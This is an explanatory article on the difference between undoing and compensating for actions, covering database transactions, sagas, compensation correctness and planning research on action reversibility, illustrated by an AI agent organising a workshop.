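# Undoing an action and compensating for it: what the difference means for agent planning and safety constraints

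## What is the difference between undoing an action and compensating for it?

Undoing an action puts things back exactly as they were before it, as when pressing "undo" after deleting a sentence from a draft brings the same draft back. Compensating for an action means taking another action that offsets it as far as possible, though the original action still happened. A shop that charges a customer by mistake can refund the money, but the refund is a second payment, and the customer has still gone some days without the money.

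Database researchers worked out the distinction in the 1970s and 1980s because they had to decide what a computer should do when a job fails halfway. Planning theorists, economists, lawyers and moral philosophers have drawn their own versions. The distinction has recently become a practical concern for people who build AI agents, which now send messages, book travel and change files without a person carrying out each step.

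Broadly, an agent is anything that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. Recent computing papers often use the word more narrowly. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) reserves it for systems built on a large language model that carry out multi-step plans with observable side effects. A state is a description of everything about the world that a given model tracks at one moment. The paper separates the state of the outside world from the agent's context, which is the text and observations it has accumulated. A programmer can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but deleting the record of a sent email from the context does not remove the email from the recipient's inbox.

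### Gray's three kinds of action

Much of the vocabulary comes from the database researcher Jim Gray. His paper *The Transaction Concept* (1981) describes transactions, which are groups of actions, such as the debit and credit in a bank transfer, that must either all take effect or have no effect. If a transaction fails partway, the system has to deal with the effects of the actions already completed, and how it can do that depends on the kind of action.

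*Unprotected* actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no cleanup. *Protected* actions, such as ordinary changes to database records, are ones the system can undo, and must undo if the transaction fails. *Real* actions cannot be undone once they have happened. Gray's examples were operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings.

The system undoes protected actions mechanically, using a log. Each entry lists the name of the changed record, its old value and its new value. If the transaction fails, the system goes back through the log and restores the old values. Gray compared the log to the string that Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth. Following the string back undid his entry but did not revive the Minotaur, which was not a protected object.

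Undoing works only up to the commit, the point after which a step's effects are permanent and visible to others, so that only a further action can alter them. If a committed transaction has underpaid someone, Gray wrote, the remedy is to run another transaction that pays the missing sum, which he called a compensating transaction. The same change to a payroll record can therefore be undone before the commit but not after it. Similarly, a travel agent cannot withdraw a completed booking with an airline and has to make a cancellation instead. The idea of compensation later grew into the saga, a long job split into steps that each have a compensating action.

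Gray found the practice in bookkeeping, where it is far older than computers. Accountants who worked on clay or in ink never altered the books. They marked the error and added a correcting entry, so the books remained a complete history of the business, including the mistakes. They could have scratched out the wrong figure instead, so compensation is sometimes a choice, made because a record of the mistake is worth keeping.

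Real actions cannot be undone, but they can still be compensated for. In *Jim Gray at IBM* (2008), Bruce Lindsay says that the compensation for firing a missile could be to "debit quantity on hand and send apologies". As this example shows, a compensating action can correct the records without repairing the damage. Gray gave a gentler example in *A Conversation with Jim Gray* (Dr. Dobb's). Once he has handed someone a dollar bill, he can only ask for it back, which is another action and requires the other person's cooperation.

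### The two definitions side by side

Let *s* be the state before an action *a*, and *a(s)* the state after it.

- **Rollback (undo):** there is an action *u* such that *u(a(s)) = s*. Doing *a* and then *u* equals doing nothing.
- **Compensation:** there is an action *c* such that *c(a(s))* is a state that someone judges acceptable, though it differs from *s*.

Zhai and colleagues define the two in nearly the same way, and they count a state as acceptable if it fits what the user now wants. Once the description of the state is fixed, the equation for rollback either holds or fails. For compensation, someone must also judge whether the state is acceptable, and people disagree about that. For example, a company that sent a wrong bill may think an apology is enough when the recipient does not.

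Theorists have often avoided this difficulty. Colombo and Pace's survey, *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, describes formal work that assumes perfect compensations, so that an action followed by its compensation has the same effect as doing nothing. They add that this assumption rarely holds in practice and is mainly used to check that compensations run in the right order. A weaker version requires only that the final state be equivalent to the original under some chosen relation. Rollback is the strictest case, where the two states must be identical.

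Their example of a bank transfer shows why that word matters. Suppose an account holds 1,000 euros, sends 100 to the wrong person and gets the 100 back. If the bank charges a fee for the return, the account is worse off. Colombo and Pace point out that even without a fee, the account differs from one that never made a transfer, because its history includes the two payments. A lender reading the statement will see them, even though a model that tracks only the balance leaves them out. The account was also 100 euros short until the money came back, so a bill due in the meantime may have gone unpaid.

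An action's lasting effect is whatever still differs after the best available repair. The repair cost is the money, time and effort that repair takes. Either can be large when the other is small. Restoring a large database from a backup may take a night's work and leave no lasting effect, whereas an apology takes almost no time or effort and may leave nearly all of the harm in place.

Rollback also requires more than a saved copy of the earlier state. In *Can You Undo It?*, a study of the tools that AI agents use, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three requirements for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state, which a saved copy provides. Whoever restores that state must already have the authority to write it back. And no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

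Restoring the old state can itself do damage if somebody else has made changes since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on text files, with one edit standing for the agent's mistake and a later edit to a different paragraph standing for a colleague's legitimate work. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the colleague's edit in all four versions of the test. A merge that removed only the mistaken edit kept the later work. When both edits fell on the same line, the merge made no change and left the conflict unresolved. If *s* is the state before the mistake and *b* is the colleague's edit, the state to aim for is *b(s)* rather than *s*. Colombo and Pace report a similar criterion from 1990, under which a compensation is sound if every later transaction that depends on the data has the same result as if the original transaction had never run.

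### Four classes of action

These definitions sort actions into four classes.

- **Read-only:** the action changes nothing in the world, so there is nothing to repair.
- **Reversible:** a rollback exists.
- **Compensable:** no rollback exists, but some compensating action leaves an acceptable state.
- **Irreversible:** there is neither a rollback nor an acceptable compensation.

Zhai and colleagues use the same four classes but label read-only actions "idempotent". The label is unfortunate because an idempotent action has the same effect done twice as done once, and deleting a file also fits that description. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, including one between compensable and irreversible for actions that are hard to recover from, where the repair needs a human, an outside process or an unbounded amount of effort.

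Some of Gray's real actions can be compensated for, and others are irreversible. If a cash dispenser gives out money in error, the customer can pay it back, but a hole drilled in a sheet of metal is permanent.

### An agent organises a workshop

Suppose an AI agent is organising a workshop. It looks up the venue's free dates and renames a file. It places a hold on a room, which it can release free of charge. It buys a speaker's ticket for 400 euros, of which 340 euros are refundable. It emails 200 guests the wrong date, and then deletes the only copy of the sign-up list.

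| Step | Class | Best repair | Repair cost | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up free dates | Read-only | None needed | None | None |
| Renames a file | Reversible | Rename it back | A moment | None |
| Holds a room | Compensable | Release the room | No fee | The venue's record of the hold, and anyone it turned away meanwhile |
| Buys a 400-euro ticket | Compensable | Return it for 340 euros | 60 euros | An account 60 euros lower, with a purchase and a refund on record |
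| Emails 200 guests the wrong date | Compensable | Send a correction | A little work, and the attention of 200 people | Guests who missed the correction or had already acted on the wrong date |
| Deletes the sign-up list | Irreversible | None acceptable | Does not apply | The list is gone |

The room is a close call. Releasing it costs nothing, and the hold counts as reversible on a coarse description that tracks only money and free rooms. But the venue has seen the hold and may have refused another customer because of it, so it fails the third of Waghmare and Sufi's requirements. The hold resembles the bank transfer that came back without a fee. The 60 euros for the ticket are both the repair cost and the amount missing from the account afterwards, so anyone adding up the damage has to take care to count them only once.

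The literature disagrees about the email. Zhai and colleagues classify a sent email followed by a correction as compensable. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for agents that operate graphical interfaces, does the same for a mistaken notification followed by a cancellation message. Waghmare and Sufi classify any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Much of the disagreement seems to come from thinking of different emails. A second email can correct a wrong date sent to 200 people, but it can't make them forget a guest's medical details. Sending the wrong date is therefore compensable, even though nobody can recall the email.

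The correction can succeed and still leave a consequence in the outside world. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) call this "phantom compensation" in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*. In their example, a supplier acts on an offer that the sender later withdraws. Similarly, a guest may already have bought a train ticket for the wrong day, and the agent's own list of actions and repairs would not show that purchase.

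One step can also prevent another from being fully repaired. Trofimov and Novikov describe invitations that name a room whose reservation the system then cancels. If the workshop agent's email gave the room as well as the date, releasing the room would clear the venue's calendar but leave 200 people with an email naming a room that is no longer booked for the workshop.

Classifying the deletion of the list also takes judgement. The agent's sent mail still contains the addresses of the 200 guests, but it does not show which of them had signed up, or in what order. The agent could ask everyone to sign up again. If the organiser needed only a head count, the new list might be good enough, and the deletion would then be compensable. But if places went to those who signed up first, no new list can replace the old one, and the deletion is irreversible.

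### Holding an action back

Gmail shows an "Undo" button after a user clicks Send. Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* explains how to choose a cancellation period of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds. After that period, the email can't be recalled, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. The button works because the message has not yet gone out, so it cancels the action before it commits rather than repairing its effects.

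Gray recommended the same treatment for real actions, which the system should log and carry out only when the transaction commits. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents. In its example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The reservations go through at once because the software can cancel them later, in the hotel's case for a fee, while the email waits in a queue. If the flight booking fails, the software cancels the reservations and discards the unsent email. In a test, the system blocked all 500 invalid emails and released all 500 valid ones. That result depends on someone having marked email beforehand as an action to hold. *Cordon* (2026), a similar design, separates local changes, which the system can undo, from effects on the outside world, which it must delay, audit or compensate for.

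Holding an email back delays it, but an email that is never sent has no lasting effect. This only helps if somebody notices the mistake while the email is still waiting, whereas a correction can follow at any time. Some actions also lose their purpose if the agent holds them back. Trofimov and Novikov mention an agent that negotiates for its user, which cannot learn how the other side will react to an offer without sending it. The workshop agent could keep its 200 emails in a queue until a person had checked the date, but it could not hold back its room request, because the venue will not set a room aside until the request arrives.

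## What does a saga guarantee when a job fails halfway?

The steps of a saga commit separately, so if one fails, the system can no longer roll back the earlier ones and has to compensate for them. The system should therefore either complete every step or compensate for the ones it has completed, starting with the latest. How well this works depends on the compensating actions, and other people may have acted on the half-finished job in the meantime.

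### Why long jobs cannot hold locks

Databases normally use locks to keep transactions from interfering with each other. A transaction locks each record it changes, and any other transaction that needs the record has to wait until the first one commits. This makes rollback safe, because no other transaction has read or changed the record and the system can restore the old value without erasing another transaction's work.

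Waiting for records is tolerable when the transaction using them lasts a fraction of a second, but a job that runs for hours or days would significantly delay the shorter, more common transactions that need the same records. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed the saga as a remedy for these delays.

The system could release the locks early, but then one failure can cause others. Colombo and Pace give the example of a transfer that pays 100 euros into an account and a second that takes 90 euros out. If the first transfer fails, the account may not hold enough for the second, which then has to fail too, along with anything that relied on it. Database researchers call this a cascading abort.

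Locks also work only within the database that issues them. A bookshop can lock its own stock records while it prepares an order. But once it has sent a request to a shipping company, it cannot roll back that company's records or undo a van's trip.

### Finishing or retreating

Under Garcia-Molina and Salem's scheme, a long job counts as a saga if a programmer can write it as a sequence of transactions, *T1* to *Tn*, with other people's transactions free to run in between. Each one releases its locks when it commits. Each also has a compensating transaction, *C1* to *Cn*. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

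- **The job succeeds:** *T1, T2, …, Tn*
- **The job fails after step *j*:** *T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C1*

The failed step does not appear in the second sequence because it never committed. The system rolls it back in the ordinary way. If the workshop agent holds a room and buys the speaker's ticket but cannot send the invitations, it returns the ticket and then releases the room.

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Colombo and Pace describe a bookshop that takes books out of stock, packs them and arranges a courier. To cancel the order, it has to unpack the books before it adds them back to the stock count. If the unpacking fails, the count should not change, since the books are not back on the shelf.

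Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of reserving a seat on a flight, which the blog post *fault tolerance and data consistency using distributed sagas* retells. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations. A saga reserves a seat, raising the count to 41, and then another customer reserves one, raising it to 42. If the saga fails, its compensation should subtract one, leaving 41. Restoring the count to 40 would erase the other customer's reservation. If the saga had kept its lock, restoring the count to 40 would have been harmless, because the other customer would still have been waiting to reserve a seat.

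The compensation therefore has to work from the current count, but it also needs information from the original step to identify which reservation to cancel. As Colombo and Pace explain, BPEL, a widely used language for describing business processes, saves a snapshot of a step's data just after the step completes and loads it when the compensation starts. The compensation can also read the current data of the process that called it.

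Ordinary transactions are isolated, which means that nobody outside can see their intermediate results. A saga is isolated only within each step. Anyone who checks the flight between the reservation and its cancellation sees one seat fewer and may book with another airline. The compensation frees the seat but does not undo that other booking.

### When the compensation itself fails

Colombo and Pace describe the life cycle of a compensation. A programmer first pairs each action with a compensation. When an action completes, the system *installs* its compensation, storing it for possible later use. If the whole job succeeds, the system discards the installed compensations. If a step fails, the system activates them. If a compensation also fails, the system may have to call in a human operator.

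Installing a compensation only after its action completes matters when steps run in parallel. The bookshop packs the books and charges the customer's bank account at the same time. If the charge fails after the packing has finished, the system unpacks the books and restocks them. If the packing has not finished, no compensation for it has been installed, so the system goes straight to restocking. In either case, the system also emails the customer that the order has failed, although this email doesn't correspond to any step of the original job.

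The life cycle handles steps that fail, but it does much less for steps that succeed and later turn out to be mistakes. When the workshop agent emails the wrong date, the email sends successfully, so nothing activates a correction. By the time someone notices, the job may have finished and the system may have discarded its compensations. Some formal models in Colombo and Pace's survey keep the compensations after the job completes, so a person or program can still activate them. Without such a system, a payroll clerk who discovers last month's overpayment has to write the correction from scratch.

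Compensating transactions also have to meet a stricter standard than the transactions they compensate for. An ordinary transaction can abort if it runs into trouble, but a saga that has started compensating can't acceptably stop partway. Database designers therefore usually require the system to keep retrying a compensating transaction until it succeeds, even after a crash. A database can ensure this for its own records, but not when the compensation depends on an airline paying a refund or a hotel answering the phone.

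When a compensation fails permanently, some models treat the failure like any other in the part of the job that started the compensation, which may trigger further compensations at a higher level. Others treat it as a special failure that only a separate error-handling routine can deal with. If the programmer has not written such a routine, the whole job fails, with some of its steps still in effect.

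Many of the models also let compensations have their own compensations. Colombo and Pace say that real cases rarely, if ever, need this and that it appeals mainly because it makes the theory tidier, but real cases do seem possible. An agent that refunds the wrong customer, for example, has to recover that money as well as pay the right one.

### When is a compensation correct?

Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, asked what a compensation should achieve when other transactions have already used the data. Here, *T* is the original transaction, *C* is its compensating transaction, and *D* is the set of *dependent* transactions, those that read something *T* wrote. A history lists operations in the order they ran.

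Their strictest criterion compares two histories that start from the same state, one containing *T*, *D* and *C* and the other containing only *D*. The compensation is sound if both can end in the same state, because that outcome could then have occurred without *T*.

This can go wrong on a flight with 100 seats, for example. At the start, 98 seats are reserved and the airline has refused nobody. *T* reserves two seats for a saga. *D* is a customer's request for one seat, which the system grants if a seat is free and refuses otherwise. *C* cancels the saga's two seats.

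| Event | With the saga | Without the saga |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 98 reserved, 0 refused | 98 reserved, 0 refused |
| *T* reserves two seats | 100 reserved, 0 refused | Does not happen |
| *D* requests one seat | 100 reserved, 1 refused | 99 reserved, 0 refused |
| *C* cancels two seats | 98 reserved, 1 refused | Does not happen |

The compensation has subtracted exactly what the saga added, yet the customer has no seat and the plane has an extra empty one. If only 90 seats had been reserved at the start, both histories would have ended with 91 reserved and nobody refused. Whether the compensation is sound therefore depends on how busy the flight is, which a programmer cannot tell from the code for *T* and *C* alone.

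Korth and colleagues guarantee soundness by requiring every operation in *C* to commute with every operation in *D*. Two operations commute if the result is the same in either order. Suppose *T* adds 2 to a number, *D* adds 5 and *C* subtracts 2. Since *C* and *D* commute, the history *T, D, C* has the same result as *T, C, D*, in which *C* immediately cancels *T* and leaves only the effect of *D*. The seat request on a nearly full flight does not commute with the cancellation, because the customer would have got the seat if the cancellation had come first.

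Many useful transactions fail the test too, because they read a value and then decide what to do. Korth and colleagues therefore define weaker kinds of soundness, in which the two final states only have to stand in a chosen relation, and choosing that relation means deciding which lasting effects to ignore. For the flight, one might require that if reservations stay within the number of seats in the history without the saga, they also do so in the history with it. The full flight meets that requirement even though a customer was refused.

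Korth and colleagues expect every compensating transaction to obey some basic rules, whichever relation they choose. If no other transaction has used a record since *T* changed it, *C* must restore that record exactly, as an ordinary undo would. Other transactions may read the data before or after *C* runs, but not partway through. *C* must also preserve any condition that held before *T* and that the dependent transactions have since established or kept true. Restoring the old seat count would break this last rule, because the count matched the passenger list before the saga and after the other customer's booking, but would not match it after the restoration.

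Sometimes a compensation can also repair the results of dependent transactions. Suppose a job adds a 200-euro invoice to four others that average 100 euros, and a report then stores the new average of 120. To cancel the job, the compensation can delete the invoice and correct the stored average to (5 × 120 − 200) / 4 = 100. The result is the same as if the invoice had never existed, as long as nobody has acted on the average of 120. But the programmer has to know that the report read the invoice and how it used the amount, and the system has to log this.

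### Proving that compensations work

Writing a correct compensation is hard even when nothing happens between the action and its reversal. In *Compensation methods to support generic graph editing*, Even and Spelt used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to look for mistakes in an editor for linked documents. They translated each editing operation and its undo operation into logic. They then tried to prove that, for every possible database state and every input, running the operation and immediately running its undo returns the database to its starting state.

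One of the operations adds a link to a set of links. Removing the link undoes this only if the link wasn't already in the set. If it was, adding it changed nothing, and removing it deletes something that was there before. Even and Spelt therefore had the original operation report whether it had added the link, and the undo operation removes the link only if it had. An agent could make the same mistake by adding a guest to a mailing list they were already on, then removing them to undo the addition. To undo the action correctly, the agent has to record at the time whether the guest was already on the list.

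Their proofs concern an undo that comes immediately after the operation. If other operations have run in between, these must be independent of the original one, for much the same reason as in the commuting example above. Even and Spelt also exclude operations that take user input or display output, which they said could not be compensated for because such operations involve the outside world.

Butler, Hoare and Ferreira (2005), in *A trace semantics for long-running transactions*, studied whole jobs instead of single operations. They used a process algebra, a notation for describing how processes run one after another or side by side, with laws for calculating what they will do. Programmers write an action *P* with its compensation *P′* as a pair. If *P* and then *Q* complete and a later step fails, the laws give the sequence

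*P; Q; Q′; P′*

If *P* and *Q* ran in parallel, their compensations run in parallel too. If the whole job succeeds, the compensations never run. A programmer can also attach a single compensation to a group of steps, replacing their separate compensations. For example, an agent that has booked a flight, hotel and car as a package might cancel all three with one request.

The main result is that a job either completes or has the same effect as doing nothing, provided that every action has a compensation that cancels it exactly and the compensations of parallel steps do not interfere with each other. This lets a programmer check the normal course of a job separately from its recovery.

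Butler and colleagues acknowledge that exact cancellation is unrealistic, and they advise engineers to keep failures with poor compensations "adequately rare". In their first example, a bookshop refunds a customer and sends a letter of apology, but no proof can show that the letter satisfies the customer.

The assumption matters even more when a job uses compensation routinely. Butler and colleagues define a "speculative choice", in which a system tries two alternatives at once, keeps one that succeeds and compensates for the other. For example, an agent could hold rooms at two venues and release one when the other confirms. In the algebra, this has the same effect as choosing one venue at the start, provided the compensations are exact and independent. In practice, the venue it released may have turned away another customer, and this can happen every time the agent uses the method, even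 when nothing fails.

### The point of no return

A saga in its basic form needs a compensation for every step, and many jobs contain a step that has none. Mehrotra and colleagues (1992), in *A Transaction Model for Multidatabase Systems*, dealt with this problem for jobs that run across several independent databases. Besides compensable steps, they distinguished two other kinds:

- **Retriable:** the step is certain to succeed eventually if the system keeps trying.
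- **Pivot:** the step is neither compensable nor retriable.

A saga should run its compensable steps first, then the pivot, then the retriable steps. Reversible steps can go with the compensable ones. If the pivot or a step before it fails, the pivot has not committed, so the system can compensate for the completed steps and stop. Once the pivot has committed, the system cannot go back, but it can finish the job by repeating each remaining step until it succeeds.

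Running the steps in another order can leave the job stuck. If an agent destroys a customer's old passport before applying for the new one, and the application fails permanently, the agent can neither finish the job nor return to the start. Gray's advice to delay real actions until the transaction commits follows the same reasoning.

The rule allows only one pivot, since a second might fail after the first had committed. If a job needs two, the systems that carry them out can use two-phase commit, in which a coordinator checks that every system is ready before telling any of them to commit. The systems hold their locks while they wait for the coordinator's decision, which brings back the delays that sagas avoid. Every system also has to cooperate, and an outside business may have no reason to let an agent keep its records locked.

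Suppose the workshop agent has the right date this time and the organiser wants the sign-up list deleted once the invitations are out. The agent could order its work as follows.

| Order | Step | Role | What the agent does if the step fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up free dates | Read-only | Stops |
| 2 | Rename the file | Reversible | Stops |
| 3 | Hold the room | Compensable | Renames the file back |
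| 4 | Buy the speaker's ticket | Compensable, at a cost of 60 euros | Releases the room and renames the file back |
| 5 | Email the 200 guests | Pivot | Returns the ticket, releases the room and renames the file back |
| 6 | Delete the sign-up list | Retriable | Tries again |

The rule doesn't set an order for the compensable steps, but the agent can choose one by comparing their repair costs. It should hold the room before it buys the ticket, because releasing the room is free and returning the ticket costs 60 euros. If it bought the ticket first and there were a one-in-ten chance of finding no room, the expected loss would be 6 euros.

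The email is the pivot because the agent may not be able to compensate for it and can't be sure that the mail service will eventually accept it. A second email can correct a mistaken date, but if the agent has to call off the whole workshop, an apology may not be an acceptable repair for guests who have already paid for travel. Even if the organiser does consider an apology acceptable, the email belongs in the same place, as the last of the compensable steps, because it is the hardest to put right.

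A real step can also involve more than one of the three roles. The mail service might deliver 120 of the 200 messages and then stop, leaving the agent past the point of no return with the step only partly done. It helps to treat the first message as the pivot and the other 199 as retriable steps, which means checking beforehand that the service will accept them all. The agent must also record which messages have gone out, because restarting from the first one would send 120 people a second invitation.

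Deleting the list is irreversible, but it can safely come last because no later step can fail and require the deletion to be undone. The agent must still be certain that the deletion will eventually succeed. Retrying won't help if the agent lacks permission to delete the file, so it should check its permissions before sending the first email.

The ordering rule, like the saga itself, protects the job against steps that fail. It doesn't help if every step succeeds and the organiser then discovers that 200 people have the wrong date. The agent would need the list to send a correction, but it has already deleted it. Unless there is a reason to delete the list at once, the agent would do better to keep it until the workshop is over.

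## How can one prove that an action can be taken back, and at what cost?

In a saga, a programmer writes each compensation in advance. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, have asked whether a program could work out how to undo an action by itself. Given a description of what each action does, the program can look for a sequence that restores the earlier state, or prove that none exists. The proof covers only what the description includes. If the description leaves out the fee for a refund, or the people who have read an email, an action that can only be compensated for counts as reversible.

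### Describing actions to a planner

STRIPS is a simple notation for planning problems, which Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021) use in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*. A state *s* is the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action *a* has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the agent can take it. It also has a set *add(a)* of facts that it makes true and a set *del(a)* of facts that it makes false. Taking the action in state *s* leads to the state

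*a(s) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)*

To hold a room, for example, the workshop agent needs the fact *room free*. Holding the room deletes that fact and adds *room held*. Releasing the room undoes both changes, so it is a reverse plan for holding it. A reverse plan is a sequence of actions, sometimes just one, as here, that leads from an action's outcome back to the state before it. Some planners replace true-or-false facts with variables that have several possible values, such as a truck's location.

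In *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings*, Koehler and Hoffmann call a single action an inverse action if it adds the facts the original action deletes and deletes the facts it adds. The inverse restores the old state as long as the original action deletes only facts that its preconditions require and adds only facts that were false. Adding a guest to a mailing list they were already on breaks the second condition, which is the mistake Even and Spelt had to guard against. A planner can avoid this mistake by making *guest not on list* a precondition of adding the guest.

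If every action has an inverse and meets both conditions, the agent can always return to where it started, so no mistake can make a solvable problem unsolvable. Koehler and Hoffmann found that most of the test problems then in common use had this property. One of the exceptions has an action for inflating a tyre but none for deflating it. The missing inverse does no harm, because no goal or other action requires a flat tyre. Planning theorists call any action without a reverse plan irreversible, a broader use of the word that includes compensable actions.

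### Finding a way back

*Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring* (Eiter, Erdem and Faber, 2004) studies reverse plans for agents that discover a mistake partway through a task. In its example, a shopper picks up the wrong, more expensive milk and cannot pay at the till. A shopper who notices sooner could make a new plan, add some steps before continuing with the old one, or backtrack by putting the milk back, taking the right one and carrying on as planned. Backtracking makes sense when it takes few steps compared with the rest of the plan.

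An action can have a reliable reverse plan even if its own outcome is unpredictable. Eiter and colleagues imagine an agent that throws a block without knowing where it will land, but can always carry a block to any place it chooses. Carrying the block back to where it started reverses the throw, wherever the block has landed. If the agent had to name the block's current location to carry it, a given carrying action would reverse the throw only when the block had landed in the named place. Eiter and colleagues call such a plan a conditional reverse plan.

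A reverse plan can also cover several actions at once. If the agent throws a block, carries it, then throws and carries it again, one trip back to the starting place undoes all four actions, whereas a saga would run four compensations in reverse order. To save time when something goes wrong, the agent can build a library of reverse plans beforehand and combine the ones it needs.

Gray's log made undoing easy because it listed the old value of every changed record. A reverse plan has to work without such a list. Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008) point out in *Undoing the effects of action sequences* that the state to return to is generally unknown, whereas in ordinary planning the program knows its goal. The throwing example works only because the action specifies where the block came from.

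Deciding whether an action is reversible is PSPACE-complete, according to *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025). It is therefore as hard in general as planning itself, and the known methods can take exponential time in the worst cases. Daum and colleagues (2016) studied the question under the name "undoability", looking only at states that the agent can reach from its starting point. They used contingent planning, in which the next step can depend on what the agent observes. This is harder still in general, since it can require exponential memory. Such checks have still had practical uses. Med and colleagues mention cloud management, where the checks confirm that an operator can undo an operation or warn that a change will be permanent.

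### One plan for every state

An agent that has to act quickly would do better with one reverse plan that always works than with a different plan to look up for each situation. Faber and colleagues call an action *uniformly reversible* if a single reverse plan works from every state under consideration, and *universally* uniformly reversible if that plan works from every state in which the agent can take the action.

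Universal uniform reversibility is the most demanding kind, but it is easier to check. Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021) prove in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* that if an action changes only variables in its precondition, and every variable has at least two possible values, then the reverse plan can involve only those precondition variables. If the plan depended on another variable, it would fail to restore that variable in some state where its value was different. A program can therefore ignore the other variables and search a much smaller problem.

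Their example is a truck on one-way roads. After driving from A to B, the truck can't drive straight back, but it can return through C. The plan "drive to C, then to A" works wherever the packages are, so driving from A to B is universally uniformly reversible. Adding a variable for whether each location is free, with room for only one truck at each, changes this result even though the roads and the truck are the same. The plan now fails whenever another truck is at C, so the drive is no longer universally uniformly reversible. The plan still works if C is free, which an agent could check before setting off.

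We can also use the smaller problem to prove that an action is irreversible. If the truck has no route from B to A when we track only its location, tracking the packages as well will not create one. Chrpa and colleagues use this to identify actions that are irreversible from every state.

### When the way back may fail

In all of this except the thrown block, each action has only one possible outcome. An airline may refuse a refund, however, and a room may go to somebody else between its release and the next request. Med, Chrpa and colleagues (2024), in *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, extended the theory to actions with several possible outcomes. A fixed sequence is no longer enough, so they use a policy, which assigns actions to states. They distinguish two kinds of reversal:

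- **Weak reversal:** after every outcome of the action, the policy has some chance of restoring the earlier state.
- **Strong reversal:** after every outcome, the policy is certain to restore it eventually.

The certainty depends on an assumption of fairness, meaning that each possible outcome of an action will eventually occur if the agent keeps repeating it. Loading a package onto a truck is strongly reversible under this assumption because, if unloading fails, the package stays on the truck and the agent can try again until it succeeds.

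In Med and colleagues' example, airing a room opens both the door and the window. Closing the window may break it, and no action in the model can repair it, so airing is only weakly reversible. They then change the example so that closing the window is safe when there is no draught. If the door was closed to begin with, the agent can now restore the room with certainty by shutting the door, trying again if it fails to close, and then shutting the window.

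There may still be no single policy that undoes an action for every starting state. The door is open after the airing whether it was open or closed before. A policy chooses its next action from the current state alone, so it cannot restore the original position in both cases. The same problem arises whenever an action changes a variable that its precondition does not fix. An agent could solve it by recording the door's position beforehand, as Even and Spelt's editor recorded whether a link was new.

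Requiring certainty also makes reversibility harder to decide. Med and colleagues (2025) showed that weak reversibility has the same complexity as ordinary planning, while strong reversibility is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm that decides it must take exponential time on some cases. When one policy must work for all states, they showed only that the complexity lies between EXPTIME and NEXPTIME.

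### What the way back costs

A strong reversal may take so many attempts that it isn't worth carrying out. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) give every action a positive cost and define two costs of reversal. Let *s* be a state before the action, *s′* one of the action's outcomes and *Π* the policy for returning to *s*.

- **Best-case reversal cost:** the maximum, over all *s* and *s′*, of the cheapest successful route from *s′* to *s* under *Π*.
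- **Worst-case reversal cost:** the maximum, over all *s* and *s′*, of the most expensive route from *s′* to *s* under *Π*.

An action is weakly reversible within a budget *k* if some policy for undoing it has a best-case cost of at most *k*, and strongly reversible within *k* if some strong policy has a worst-case cost of at most *k*. The best case assumes good luck while undoing the action, but still allows for the action's worst outcome. Only the strong budget limits the cost the agent might actually incur.

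The main example is an agent that shops online. It can search for items, add one to the cart or remove it, and order what is in the cart. If the user regrets the order, the agent can cancel it before it ships or return the item afterwards. Returning an item costs 10 and every other action costs 1. Adding an item to the cart can fail if the item has just become unavailable, and the agent then has to search again.

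| Action to reverse | Outcome | Way back | Best-case cost | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add to cart | The item is in the cart | Remove it | 1 | 1 |
| Add to cart | The item is unavailable | Search again | 1 | 1 |
| Place order | The order has not shipped | Cancel, search, add to cart | 3 | No limit |
| Place order | The order has shipped | Return, search, add to cart | 12 | No limit |

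Adding an item to the cart is strongly reversible within a budget of 1. Undoing an order needs a budget of 12 even in the best case, because the order may have shipped. The last step in undoing it is to add the item to the cart again, which can fail, and *n* failures bring the cost of reversing a shipped order to 12 + 2*n*. Under the fairness assumption the agent will eventually succeed, but the worst-case cost has no limit.

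A reversal can have no worst-case limit on its cost and still be unlikely to cost much. If adding to the cart succeeded nine times in ten, reversing a shipped order would cost 10 + 2/0.9 on average, or about 12.2. Canonaco and colleagues do not calculate averages because their models include the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. They suggest that an agent ask a person before taking an action that has no acceptable worst-case limit, which in this example would include nearly every purchase.

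### Testing 1,871 actions

Canonaco and colleagues tested their method on 1,871 actions from 20 standard planning problems. To keep the search manageable, they looked only for policies confined to the variables in the action's precondition. The method requires that the action change no other variables, which is true of 1,178 of the actions. The other 693 cannot have a single strong policy that works from every state.

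A policy that works in the restricted search also works in the full problem, but the restricted search may miss a lower-cost policy or one with a cost limit.

| Result | Actions | What holds in the full problem |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly reversible | 900 | The reversal exists, perhaps at a lower cost |
| – also strongly reversible, with a worst-case limit | 383 | The limit holds, and a lower one may exist |
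| – also strongly reversible, with no worst-case limit | 506 | The guarantee holds, but another policy may have a limit |
| – no strong policy found | 10 | A strong policy may exist |
| – separate policies found that do not combine | 1 | Undecided |
| Irreversible from every state | 158 | The action is irreversible |
| Unclassified | 813 | Undecided |

The last of the 900 arose because the program searches for a separate policy for each outcome of an action and then joins them. It can join strong policies only if no two of them assign an action to the same state. If two did, an agent following one policy might switch to the other partway back.

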